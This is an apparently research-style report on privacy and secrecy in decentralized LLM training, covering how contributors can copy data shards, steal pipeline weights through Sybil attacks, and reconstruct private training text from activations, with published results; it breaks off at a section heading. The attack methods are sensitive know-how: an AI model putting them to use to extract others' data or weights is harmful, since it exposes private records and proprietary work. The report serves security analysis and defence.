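# What distributed compute contributors can learn about training data, model architecture and training recipes

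## What compute contributors hold when a model's weights are hidden

Distributed training over the internet builds an AI model on computers that belong to many people and organisations and communicate over ordinary broadband. Contributors supply the machines, and a run owner chooses the training data, model design and training method, and usually coordinates the work. The attraction is mostly price, because a lot of computing hardware sits idle and a group that cannot afford a data centre may be able to borrow enough of it.

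Several runs of this kind have finished. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days in May and June 2026 on 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes that run and its software. These runs are small by commercial standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest earlier internet runs used about a thousand times less compute than centralized training.

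Both runs used public text, so their owners had little to fear from a curious contributor. A company that wanted to protect a private dataset and a proprietary method might arrange the run so that no contributor holds the complete weights. Each contributor would still handle something derived from the data, run software that encodes part of the design, and exchange intermediate results with other machines.

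### One training step

A language model learns by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has 262,208 entries for Covenant-72B. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The length of that list, 8,192 in Covenant-72B, is the model's width. The lists pass through a stack of 80 layers, and each layer multiplies them by its weights and mixes information between positions in the text. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of being the next token.

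The correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The loss measures the model's error as the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and computes gradients, which show how much the loss would change if a given number changed slightly.

An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the weights, g is their gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were both trained with the AdamW optimizer, which also keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square and uses them to scale each weight's step. The learning rate, the batch size (how many stretches of text go into one step) and the number of layers are hyperparameters, which are settings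 that people choose rather than values the model learns.

The chain rule makes it possible to divide a model among strangers. If a block of layers turns an input X into an output X′, the gradient for the block's own weights θ is (∂X′/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to X′. The machine that holds the block therefore needs only its input activations and the gradient from the block above to compute this gradient, and doesn't need any text, correct answers or other layers' weights.

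### Two ways of dividing the work

In data parallelism, every contributor trains a copy of the whole model on different text and shares the resulting updates. Covenant-72B was trained this way. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 processors and downloaded data shards, which are files of text already converted to tokens. It then trained on its own for 30 steps, each on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 11.8 million tokens. It subtracted its new weights from its old ones to get a pseudo-gradient, which stands in for the gradient that machines in a data centre would exchange at every step. The participant compressed the pseudo-gradient more than 146-fold and uploaded it to online storage. Everyone downloaded a selection of these files, averaged them and applied the result, which made all copies identical again before the next round.

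Pipeline parallelism divides the layers instead. Each contributor holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and text passes through the stages in order. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each. Small coordinating programs called trainers held the text and none of the weights. A trainer sent a sequence to a machine at the first stage, collected the activations, passed them to a machine at the second, and so on until the last stage computed the loss. The gradients then travelled back along the same route. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, and contributors could join only the five middle stages, which Avraham and colleagues call the body.

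| | Data parallelism, as in Covenant-72B | Pipeline parallelism, middle stage, as in Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | All the weights and its own optimizer state | The weights and optimizer state of one stage |
| Receives | Shards of tokenized text; other participants' pseudo-gradients | Activations from the stage before; activation gradients from the stage after; averaged weights for its own stage |
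| Computes | Complete training steps, including the loss | Forward and backward passes through its own layers, then an optimizer step on them |
| Sends | A compressed pseudo-gradient every 30 steps | Activations onward; activation gradients back; 5% of its stage's weights every 20 steps |

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for catching contributors who sabotage a pipeline. For security, it assumes that honest machines run the first and last layers, because those layers process the data and compute the loss. A contributor running layers in the middle would then handle only activations and their gradients.

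Pluralis-8B may not have achieved even that separation. One sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 activations at every stage boundary, or about 671 megabits, which is far too much for a home connection. Before sending its activations, each stage subtracts a fixed embedding for each token and compresses the remainder to roughly 51 numbers per token. The receiver expands those numbers and adds the fixed embedding back. Avraham and colleagues mention only that both sides have the embedding available. But to add back the right embedding, the receiver needs information that identifies the token at each position, so contributors in the middle stages probably received the token numbers too, or something equivalent.

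Routing also affects what contributors can learn. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, an account of the company's earlier 7.5-billion-parameter run, Snewin describes the trainers as having complete knowledge of the network's architecture. This is harmless while the run owner operates the trainers. But in September 2026, a test run called Pluralis-13B replaced the centralized trainers with direct routing between peers, according to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*. With direct routing, contributors' machines do part of the work that a trusted machine used to do.

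A run owner who wants to hide the weights cannot use ordinary data parallelism, because it gives every participant the full model. In Covenant-72B, for example, every participant held the current model in full after each round. *Democratizing AI*, by the company Nous Research, describes new participants in its Psyche network downloading the whole model before they begin. This was the usual arrangement as of March 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that most attempts at decentralized training required each computer to download the entire model. Unless special hardware locks a machine's memory against its own owner, hiding the weights requires dividing the model among machines, and over home connections that has so far meant a pipeline. Within each stage of the pipeline, machines that hold copies of the same layers can still use data parallelism. A pipeline also sacrifices some secrecy, because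 it puts activations on contributors' machines for every sequence they process.

### What there is to keep secret, and from whom

Besides the weights, the training data, architecture and training recipe may be worth protecting. The data is the text itself. The architecture is the model's design, including the number and width of its layers, the kind of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones) and the vocabulary. The recipe is everything else that turns data and computing power into a good model, including the data mixture (the share of training text from each kind of source), the order in which the kinds appear, and the optimizer's settings.

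Lidin and colleagues published all of this for Covenant-72B, so their disclosures show what another owner might prefer to hide. The recipe includes a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and a final annealing phase, a short stage on higher-quality text in which the learning rate falls quickly. The data for that phase was about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text. The recipe also includes fixes made during training, which are hard to guess from a finished model. For example, when the loss stopped improving late in training, the team cut the rate at which it applied the pooled updates from 1 to 0.65, and that helped.

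A contributor can learn one of these secrets without learning the others. They might learn that a fifth of the training text is code without reading any of it, or copy ten thousand documents and still have little idea of the overall proportions.

What leaks also depends on how the contributor behaves. An honest-but-curious contributor does the assigned work correctly but records and analyses everything that passes through its machine. This is the most important case because nothing in the contributor's output looks wrong. SENTINEL flags machines whose activations or gradients leave the normal range, so a machine that only keeps copies would pass every check. Pluralis's software verifies that a joining machine runs an unmodified client. But Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the node then runs on hardware the operator neither owns nor controls, and that the operator has no privileged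 channel for inspecting it.

A Sybil operator controls several machines that appear to belong to different people. A single contributor to a pipeline has one stage and a sample of the traffic, but a Sybil operator can combine several stages, or many samples from the same stage.

An outsider who sees only traffic, such as an internet provider, can learn much less. Nous Research notes that connections in Psyche can be encrypted from end to end. The outsider would then see only the addresses, sizes and timing of messages.

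*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) ranks attackers differently, by what they can do. The lowest rank can only cause hardware failures, the next can steal data during training, and the highest can alter values in transit. Most later work on pipelines has focused on the highest rank. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, list inferring private data from activations and gradients among the known threats, but concentrate on sabotage.

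### How Unextractable Protocol Models hide the weights

Dividing a model into stages does not protect it from a patient Sybil operator. Machines come and go throughout a long run (Pluralis-8B logged 669 arrivals and 607 departures), so an operator can copy one stage, leave, and return under another name to copy a different one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) calls this a piecewise Sybil attack and estimates the probability of copying every stage as [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S, where S is the number of stages, R is the number of machines at each stage, p is the attacker's share of all machines, and T is the number of times the system randomly reassigns machines. With 30 stages, ten machines at each, and an attacker who controls one machine in a thousand, that probability exceeds 99% after 1,000 reassignments.

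The remedy is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour. Activations pass through V, the last matrix of one stage, and then U, the first matrix of the next, so these two matrices affect the output only through their product VU. Given a random invertible matrix T (not the number of reassignments, also written T), the first stage stores VT in place of V, the next stage stores T⁻¹U in place of U, and both delete T. Because VTT⁻¹U = VU, the complete model computes exactly what it did before, although the activations that cross the boundary are different. The two stages later repeat the procedure on the changed weights with a new random matrix.

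Copies taken at different times do not fit together, as an example with single numbers illustrates. Let V = 3 and U = 2, so that the correct product is 6. A first transform of 5 changes the pair to 15 and 0.4, and a second transform of 2 changes it to 30 and 0.2. The product is 6 each time. But an attacker who copied the first stage after one transform and the next stage after two has 15 and 0.2, which gives 3. To correct this, the attacker needs the factor that accumulated between the two copies, which is 2 here. In a real model this factor is a full matrix, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. At a width of 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries.

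Two details of the design close obvious gaps. A contributor learns the most recent transform at its own boundary and could use it to connect copies that are one change apart, so newcomers must wait for two changes before they can start work. In transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its input to its output, so one matrix in every stage has to depend on the transforms at both of that stage's boundaries. Long and colleagues estimate that an attacker must then copy all the stages within three consecutive changes, and that the probability falls to roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where T is again the number of time steps. In the example above, it drops from near certainty to less than 10⁻⁴².

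That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Long and colleagues want 3pR to stay below about 0.2, but with 50 machines at each stage and an operator who controls 1% of the pool, it is 1.5, which is too high for the formula to be reassuring. They recommend keeping each machine at the stage it first received, which makes it harder for an operator to collect stages by rejoining. The scheme also relies on neighbouring contributors to delete old transforms, and a run owner cannot verify the deletion on other people's computers.

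An attacker could also use activations to solve for the bridge matrix. If the same text passed through the model before and after a series of changes, the two sets of activations would differ by exactly that matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same text rarely recurs at the right time and forged activations should be statistically detectable. Their view seems reasonable for a large dataset.

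The transforms add little overhead. Applying one every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Small GPT-2 models trained with rotation-like (orthogonal) transforms reached a final loss within 0.01 of that of models trained without transforms. When a trained model was answering queries, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time and 10% to GPU memory use.

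Long and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could repair a mismatched set of stages. They took versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, treated each layer as a stage and combined layers from different times. The combined model predicted text no better than one with random weights, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) above 60,000. Reducing perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%. They generally measure protection by the ratio of an attacker's cost to the original cost. The mismatched weights therefore still save an attacker some training, perhaps as much as 40% of the tokens when the target is a perplexity of 20. This figure comes from simple fine-tuning of one small model, and a better repair method might save more.

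The method is also not yet ready for routine use. All the experiments simulated the network on a single machine and left out side channels such as timing. The transforms do not work with AdamW because it stores squared gradients, which lose the signs a transform would need. The training experiments used Muon instead. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, and the procedure that Avraham and colleagues published for its contributors has no transform step. Going by that description, the run kept its weights from contributors by dividing the model and withholding the two ends.

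Even a perfect version would protect only the weights. Long and colleagues write that in their setting "the model architecture, hyperparameters, and datasets can be open-sourced", and that participants can reuse elsewhere any code or data they receive unprotected. This openness doesn't conflict with their aim, which is a model that the public can help build but nobody can run without paying. However, the method doesn't help an owner keep a dataset private. A transformed matrix has the same dimensions as the original, so a contributor can still read the model's width from it. The contributor's machine also still receives working activations, computed from real training text and matched to the weights it holds. Activation inversion uses such activations to try to reconstruct the text.

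## How training data reaches contributors and how much each one sees

In a data-parallel run, the run owner sends contributors the training text, so they don't have to reconstruct it. In a pipeline, the operators of the trainers and of the first and last stages also receive it directly.

### From a document to a shard

A document usually starts in a large collection of raw text, such as a crawl of the web or a company's archive. The run owner removes duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on a quality filter, then converts the rest to tokens. Software typically joins the tokens end to end and cuts them into samples of fixed length, which was 2,048 tokens for Covenant-72B. A short web page may share a sample with several others, while a long report is split across many samples. The owner then groups the samples into data shards and puts them where contributors can fetch them.

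Most large runs tokenize their data in advance. The Kempner Institute's *Prepare tokenized data*, a guide for users of its training software, recommends pre-tokenized files for datasets of several terabytes and for runs that others must be able to reproduce exactly. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues tokenized everything beforehand to spare contributors' machines the work and to ensure that the software checking each contributor's work used the same record of which data that contributor had been assigned.

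A contributor therefore receives data that the owner has already filtered, and the filtering may have taken more effort than collecting the raw text. The shards leave out the documents the owner rejected, and they need not include labels showing where the text came from.

What a contributor can learn from one file also depends on whether the data was shuffled before it was split. In one example from NVIDIA, engineers shuffled all the sequences in a dataset and spread them evenly over 1,734 files. A contributor with one of those files would have a random sample of the whole dataset. Without shuffling, a file might contain data from a single source, and its holder would learn a lot about that source and little about the rest.

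### Why tokens and encryption don't hide the text

A shard stores text as a long list of numbers, and anyone with the tokenizer's vocabulary can turn them back into text, because the tokenizer is close to a lookup table. If the vocabulary assigns 17 to "the", 402 to "patient" and 9,316 to "recovered", then 17, 402, 9,316 decodes to "the patient recovered". Covenant-72B used the public tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3 models, so decoding a shard would take a few lines of code.

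An owner could keep the tokenizer secret, since a machine can train on token numbers without the text they stand for, but this would probably only delay a determined reader. Each number always stands for the same piece of text, as in a substitution code. With billions of tokens to study, a reader could match the most frequent numbers to the most common words and use those matches to work out others. In data parallelism, the reader would also have the model's embeddings, which tend to be similar for related words.

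Encryption in transit hides the text from outsiders but not from the node that trains on it, because that node has the key. The node's software has to decrypt the tokens before it can look up their embeddings, and whoever controls the machine can then copy the tokens from its memory or disk. Encrypting the stored files doesn't prevent this, because the training software needs the key to those files too.

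*DataGuard* (2026), a design for training chips that protect private data, responds to a related weakness in operating systems, whose access controls stop protecting data once an application has permission to read it. In that setting, the data's owner controls the device and distrusts only the application. A run owner who relies on outside contributors is in a worse position, because the contributor controls the device and can also alter the application.

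### How contributors fetch and keep the data

In Nous Research's Psyche network, a run can use one of three kinds of data provider. With a local provider, each client is responsible for its own copy of the training data. With the other two, clients get the data from a server over HTTP or TCP. During training, a coordinating program on the Solana blockchain issues a random seed that determines which data each client should use.

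A local data provider exposes the most training data, since a client with a full copy of the dataset can read all of it even if it trains on only 1%. A server can limit this by checking each client's identity and sending only the batch assigned to it. The random seed determines which samples an honest client will use, but a dishonest client can request others, and a server that answers every request will send them.

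Covenant-72B kept its shards in object storage, a cloud service that holds files and delivers them on request. Peers downloaded shards ahead of time and replaced used ones in the background, so that training never paused for a download. This is also ordinary practice in data centres. MosaicML's *Shard Retrieval*, the documentation for a data-loading library, describes a setting for how far ahead to download.

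Covenant-72B's peers downloaded more data than they trained on. According to hsparks-codes (2025), a programmer who proposed a fix for unreliable downloads in the run's software, a node downloads each shard as a file of tokens and a companion file of sample identifiers. It downloads the next pair while using the current one. Separate code then selects the samples assigned to that node, so the token file on its disk also contains samples meant for other peers.

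Any peer that stayed for the whole run may have downloaded the entire dataset, because all the peers seem to have worked through the same shards at the same time. The validator, which is the participant that scores everyone else's work, ran the same shard-handling code as the peers and could score a peer only if that peer's samples were in the shard it had open.

The standard client deleted each old shard after switching to a new one. This saves disk space but doesn't keep the data secret, because a modified client could keep every file. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to check and pay contributors. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Gauntlet, acknowledges that peers can freely modify their own software.

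The annealing data was the most carefully chosen and seems to have been the most widely distributed. A January 2026 software update, *v2.1.19* by joellidin (2026), locked every node to a single shard from round 6,100, when the annealing phase began, and turned off shard switching and deletion. The update also revised the contributors' instructions for copying that shard with rclone, a bulk transfer tool. Every peer apparently had the complete shard, although each would have trained on only about 1.1 billion tokens, out of 14.2 billion in total, during the 90 rounds of annealing.

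### How much of the dataset one contributor sees

If twenty peers had divided Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens equally, each would have trained on 55 billion, or 5%. By the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 41 billion words, or about 400,000 long books.

A peer that stayed for all 6,190 rounds and processed 11.8 million tokens in each would have seen somewhat more than this, about 73 billion tokens or 6.6% of the total. The share is above 5% because the run accepted work from an average of only 16.9 peers per round. These figures are not fully consistent, since 16.9 peers working at that rate would have processed 1.23 trillion tokens, more than the total. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, its token counts are estimates because contributors send back only pseudo-gradients and can change how much text they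 process. Some of the 73 billion tokens may also be repeats, since the assignments could overlap.

The share was similar in Gauntlet's first public run, which trained a much smaller model of 1.2 billion weights. The standard script set a target of about 400,000 tokens per peer in each of 20,000 rounds, or 8 billion tokens for a peer that took part in every round. The run pooled updates from the 15 best peers at a time, so each had about a fifteenth of the data. A much larger pool would reduce the share, but with a thousand equal peers, each would still see 1.1 billion of Covenant-72B's tokens.

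Those figures count only the text that a peer trains on, and copying text is far quicker than training on it. Covenant-72B's vocabulary is too large for two-byte numbers, which stop at 65,535, so each token would normally take four bytes and one round's worth would take 47 megabytes. A peer had 20 minutes to train on that text, but downloading it would take less than a second at 500 megabits per second, the speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed for each peer. The full 1.1 trillion tokens would occupy 4.4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and would take about 20 hours to download. Unless the server restricts what each peer can fetch, a contributor's computing power puts almost no limit on how much it can copy.

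If the server does enforce assignments, how much of the dataset an operator sees depends on its share of the work and on how often the owner repeats the data. Suppose the operator holds a fraction p of the slots, and the software assigns every sample to a random slot on each pass through the dataset. The operator misses a given sample with probability 1 − p on one pass and (1 − p)^e on all of e passes. It can therefore expect to see a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^e of the dataset at least once.

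| Operator's share of slots | One pass | Two passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67.2% |

Owners often repeat data they value. Nous Research planned to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, on about 18 trillion tokens of web text and five passes over 0.2 trillion tokens of code. If data were assigned at random on each pass, an operator holding a tenth of the slots throughout the planned run would see 10% of the web text and 41% of the code.

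The formula assumes that assignments on different passes are independent, that the operator's share stays constant, and that the operator receives only its assigned samples. If the software gave each slot the same samples on every pass, coverage would stay at p. If peers download whole shards, coverage can be much higher.

An operator's share of the data is also hard to judge from the number of identities it uses. Gauntlet squares each peer's score before dividing the rewards, which encourages an operator with ten processors to combine them into one strong peer. That peer may process as much text as ten weak ones, so p should measure the operator's share of the data rather than its share of the identities.

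The share of samples an operator sees can differ from the share of documents, because long documents are split across samples. A report of 10,000 tokens takes up about five samples. If the owner shuffled samples independently, an operator who saw 10% of them would have a 41% chance of getting at least one piece of the report, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five. Splitting and shuffling therefore give some protection to long documents, but none to a web page that fits inside one sample.

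Pipelines increase the share of the training text that each contributor handles, because every sample passes through every stage. If twenty machines use data parallelism alone, each handles 5% of the text. If they are arranged in five stages of four machines, each handles 25%. Machines at the middle stages would receive the text as activations, perhaps with token numbers as in Pluralis-8B, so the larger share matters most if a contributor can turn activations back into text.

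### How checking for cheating exposes more data

An owner who pays strangers for computation needs a way to confirm that they did it. The most direct check is to repeat the work, which requires the same data. In Psyche's design, clients recompute one another's results and compare them. Small rounding differences build up even between identical processors, so verifiers have to judge whether two results are similar enough. Nous Research described finding a practical way to do this as an open problem.

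Repeating batches on a second client to check for cheating exposes more of the training data to operators. If a randomly chosen second client repeats every batch, an operator with a tenth of the slots sees 19% of the data in one pass instead of 10%. If only one batch in ten is repeated, the operator sees about 11%. Occasional checks therefore reveal much less than repeating every batch, but they also catch fewer cheats.

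Failures and rejected work also expose the data to more contributors. When a Psyche client stops responding, other clients train on its data, which it may already have read. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round. The run discarded about three in ten submissions, but the peers that made them still had access to their assigned data.

Gauntlet avoids repeating a contributor's training. Its validator measures how much a submitted update improves the model on a given set of text D:

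LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

θ is the current weights, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, L is the loss, and β is a small number that scales the update. The validator computes this score twice, once on the peer's assigned data and once on random data from outside the assignment. An update should help most on the text that produced it. For example, if a peer's update reduces the loss by 0.010 on its assigned data and by 0.007 on the random data, the peer probably trained on its assigned data. If the peer had copied someone else's update, there would be no consistent difference between the two scores. The validator keeps a running average of which score was higher, which affects the peer's pay.

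To run the test, a validator needs the current model, the peer's assigned data and some other data for comparison. Because it may have to check any peer in any round, it needs access to essentially the whole dataset. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023), an analysis of incentives in this kind of system, includes among a validator's costs those of obtaining the model and the test data. On Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant-72B used, validators are participants who put up a deposit of digital tokens. Decentralizing the checks would thus give outsiders more access to the data than ordinary contributors need.

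A run owner with private data could solve this part of the problem by operating the only validator. Scoring should take little compute compared with training, because it uses small batches and validators in the 1.2-billion-weight run compared just five peers per round. With a single validator, however, contributors would have to trust the owner's scores, which gives up some of the openness that attracts people to these networks.

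Some checks use no training text. Gauntlet also checks that an update arrives on time and has the right format, and it compares two values from each of the peer's weight matrices with the corresponding values in the validator's copy. These checks catch peers that are late, broken or out of sync, but a peer that copies another's update can pass them. Dolatabadi and colleagues' pipeline checks don't need readable text either.

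### Whom a private data server protects

Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* states that "Participants can maintain data privacy when running their own data server." Whether this is true depends on who owns the computers that fetch data from the server.

A participant that trains on its own data using its own machines never has to share the raw text. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model this way, without pooling their data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields interact, gives the example of hospitals that can't easily share patient records. Each hospital trains locally and sends back only model updates, though these may reveal something about the records.

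A run owner who needs other people's computers can use a private server to keep the dataset from Nous Research, cloud storage companies and anyone outside the run. The owner can also see which files each client requests and refuse unusual requests. But contributors must still receive the text they train on in a form their machines can read, and the server can't control what they do with it afterwards.

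The owner can choose contributors carefully. Nous Research says a group of trusted participants can train a model on Psyche by themselves, and it planned to screen the companies and individuals supplying computers to its test network before opening the network to everyone. Covenant-72B had no approval process, and at least 70 different peers contributed to it. Screening makes a leak less likely and gives the owner someone to hold responsible, but an approved contributor can copy the data it receives as easily as an anonymous one.

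None of the major open runs has tested these protections, because their training data was already public. Covenant-72B used web text from the DCLM collection, and Gauntlet's earlier run used FineWebEdu. Consilience combined web text from FineWeb and FineWeb-2 with code from The Stack V2. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the company's later runs as happening "fully in the open".

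## Recovering training text from activations and returned gradients

The middle stages of a pipeline need only activations and gradients, but published attacks recover much of the training text from these, at least when the run starts from a public model.

### The two ends of the pipeline

The first stage needs the token IDs to look up embeddings, and the last stage needs the correct next tokens to compute the loss. These targets are the input shifted by one token. If the text is "the patient recovered quickly", the input is "the patient recovered" and the targets are "patient recovered quickly". A contributor who sees only the targets therefore misses only the first word, "the".

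*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats leaking the targets as equivalent to leaking the text. In split learning, a trusted client keeps the data and some layers while an untrusted server computes the others. In the simplest version, the client keeps only the first layers and sends the server both activations and targets. For a language model, those targets reveal the text. In the U-shaped version, the client also keeps the last layers and computes the loss itself, which doubles the traffic in each step. The server receives activations from the client's first layers and, later, a gradient from the client's last layers.

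Pluralis-8B had the same structure, but its middle stages probably received the token numbers too. If so, contributors to that run could recover training text without an attack. The attacks below matter for pipelines that withhold the token numbers.

### Why activations determine the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some conditions, different texts produce different activations in a transformer. This holds even though several of the transformer's operations discard information. The proof covers a newly initialized model and shows that training preserves the property. Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two texts with matching activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the proof's conditions. The remaining difficulty is computing the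 text efficiently from the activations.

Someone who holds all the earlier layers can recover the text one token at a time. In a language model, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so an attacker can try every vocabulary entry in the first position, keep the one that reproduces the recorded activation, and move on to the second. With Covenant-72B's vocabulary of 262,208 entries and a sequence of 2,048 tokens, this takes at most about 537 million trials, compared with 262,208^2,048 possible sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

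A contributor at the third stage doesn't have the weights of the first two stages, so it can't run this search. Hiding those weights therefore also gives the training text some protection, but only weak protection if a close copy of the early layers is public.

### How activation inversion works

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, replaced the missing layers with those of a public model. They assumed that the run owner was fine-tuning a published model on private text and that an honest-but-curious contributor held one stage. Fine-tuning changes early layers very little. When they compared a model's activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning, the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) was close to 100% in the early layers and above 50% in the later ones.

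The attacker first runs public text through the published model's early layers and records the activations that would reach the attacker's stage. This produces a shadow dataset of activations paired with their source text. The attacker then trains a decoder to predict the text's tokens from the activations, using the same loss as a language model. The decoder resembles a small language model without an embedding layer. Finally, the attacker feeds it the activations recorded during the private run and reads the predicted text.

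Dai and colleagues tested this on GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B. Each model was split into six pipeline stages for fine-tuning, and the contributor running the third stage tried to recover the private text. The shadow text came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The private text came from scientific papers, two general collections (OpenWebText and The Pile) and randomly generated personal details. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over the data to make the private model's activations differ as much as possible from the public model's.

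| Model | ROUGE-L across the four datasets | Emails recovered exactly | Phone numbers recovered exactly | Birthdays recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.84–0.98 | 55% | 25% | 100% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 0.80–0.97 | 62% | 42% | 99% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.79–0.96 | 42% | 16% | 95% |

ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording appears in the same order in the reconstruction, and a perfect copy scores 1. The introduction attributes the 62% for emails to GPT2-XL, but the results attribute it to Bloom-7B1, as shown here.

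Many of the failures were near misses. The decoder turned the phone number 891-319-7880 into "91-3 197880", which counted as a failure although only the first digit was missing. Long random strings were the hardest to recover, and the attack got between 4% and 17% of 32-digit identifiers exactly right. It recovered ordinary prose much better, so it seems more dangerous to a company's documents than to the passwords in them.

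Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the same details by prompting the fine-tuned models. The better of two methods recovered at most 18% of emails and 1% of phone numbers. A contributor who records activations can therefore learn details that a user of the finished model probably could not.

### How far the attack reaches

Moving a contributor further from the input weakens the attack, because fine-tuning changes the later layers more, but it is not a dependable defence. Even where the similarity between public and private activations fell below 60%, the perplexity of the recovered text stayed below 40. The text was awkward, but an attacker could still infer some of the original. Model size made little difference between 355 million and 7.1 billion weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) extends inversion of internal states to models with 70 billion weights.

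The decoder's design mattered much more. The recovered text had a perplexity between 1.7 and 17 when the decoder's architecture matched the victim model's, and between 25 and 7,405 when the decoder was built like Mistral or Qwen2.5 instead. Dai and colleagues call the attack with mismatched decoders almost completely ineffective on Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, and they list this dependence on a matching architecture as a key limitation.

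The experiment didn't test whether a secret architecture would stop the attack, because the mismatched decoders still trained on activations from the correct public model. They did well on the shadow text and failed only on new text, which suggests that they overfit the shadow data. Other attacks succeed with decoders whose architecture is very different from the victim model's. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) used a linear decoder, which is about the simplest kind, on activations from halfway through GPT-2. The decoder recovered 63% of Wikipedia tokens, 65% of source-code tokens and every token of some artificial clinical notes that followed a template.

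A secret architecture would hinder the attacker at an earlier step by making it harder to find a public model to imitate. Dai and colleagues assumed that a contributor can infer the overall design from its own stage. This assumption is reasonable for a standard transformer, whose layers are nearly identical, but less so for an unusual design.

Training from scratch is the most important untested case. No public model has the same weights, so an attacker cannot build the shadow dataset the way Dai and colleagues did. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activations still determine the text, but not that a contributor without the earlier layers could recover it.

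An attacker might get matching pairs of text and activations another way. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies networks that answer users' queries, where a participant can send in its own text and record what arrives at its machine. A training contributor normally can't choose the text, but it could if the network also answered public queries with the same weights. The pairs would then come from the exact model being trained. Activations for the same token also tend to resemble one another in early layers, so a contributor with billions of them might be able to treat them as a crude substitution cipher. Neither approach seems to have been tried on a model during pretraining, so it is unclear whether the training text would stay secret against them.

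### Whether changing the transforms would help

Unextractable Protocol Models multiply the activations at each stage boundary by random matrices that change over time, so a decoder trained on a public model's activations wouldn't fit the transformed ones. Long and colleagues tested the method against weight theft, but nobody appears to have measured whether it stops activation inversion.

Changing the transforms may not add much protection, because both contributors at a boundary need each new transform to update their weights. Suppose the original activations are Z and a contributor receives ZT₀T₁T₂, where T₀ combines all the changes made before it joined, and T₁ and T₂ are later ones. A curious contributor can keep T₁ and T₂ instead of deleting them, then use their inverses to recover ZT₀. All the activations it records then share the same transform, T₀, however often the transforms change.

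Only T₀ is still unknown. If the run is fine-tuning a public model, the contributor can probably estimate T₀. The first weight matrix in the contributor's stage is roughly T₀⁻¹U, where U is the published matrix, so comparing the two gives T₀ with a small error from fine-tuning. In a run from scratch, T₀ would add little protection, because a decoder trained on matching pairs could learn to undo a fixed matrix. The transforms would still protect against someone who intercepts the traffic without knowing them.

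Experiments with similar methods fit this reasoning. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, report that three early versions of their system, protected only by rotations, leaked between 18% and 66% of tokens. Their later reanalysis, *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, reports that a rotation hid the activations from someone tapping the connection but not from whoever controlled the server, which held the key to undo it.

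Transforming activations protects them better when the machine processing them has no access to the transform. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) keeps its mixing matrices inside protected hardware and sends only mixed activations to an outside processor. With strong, fresh mixing, attempts to separate the activations failed. But GELO applies to answering queries rather than training, and its evaluation does not include a complete attack on the text. It also outsources only the heaviest computations, so the protected hardware must do the rest.

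### Noise, compression and blending

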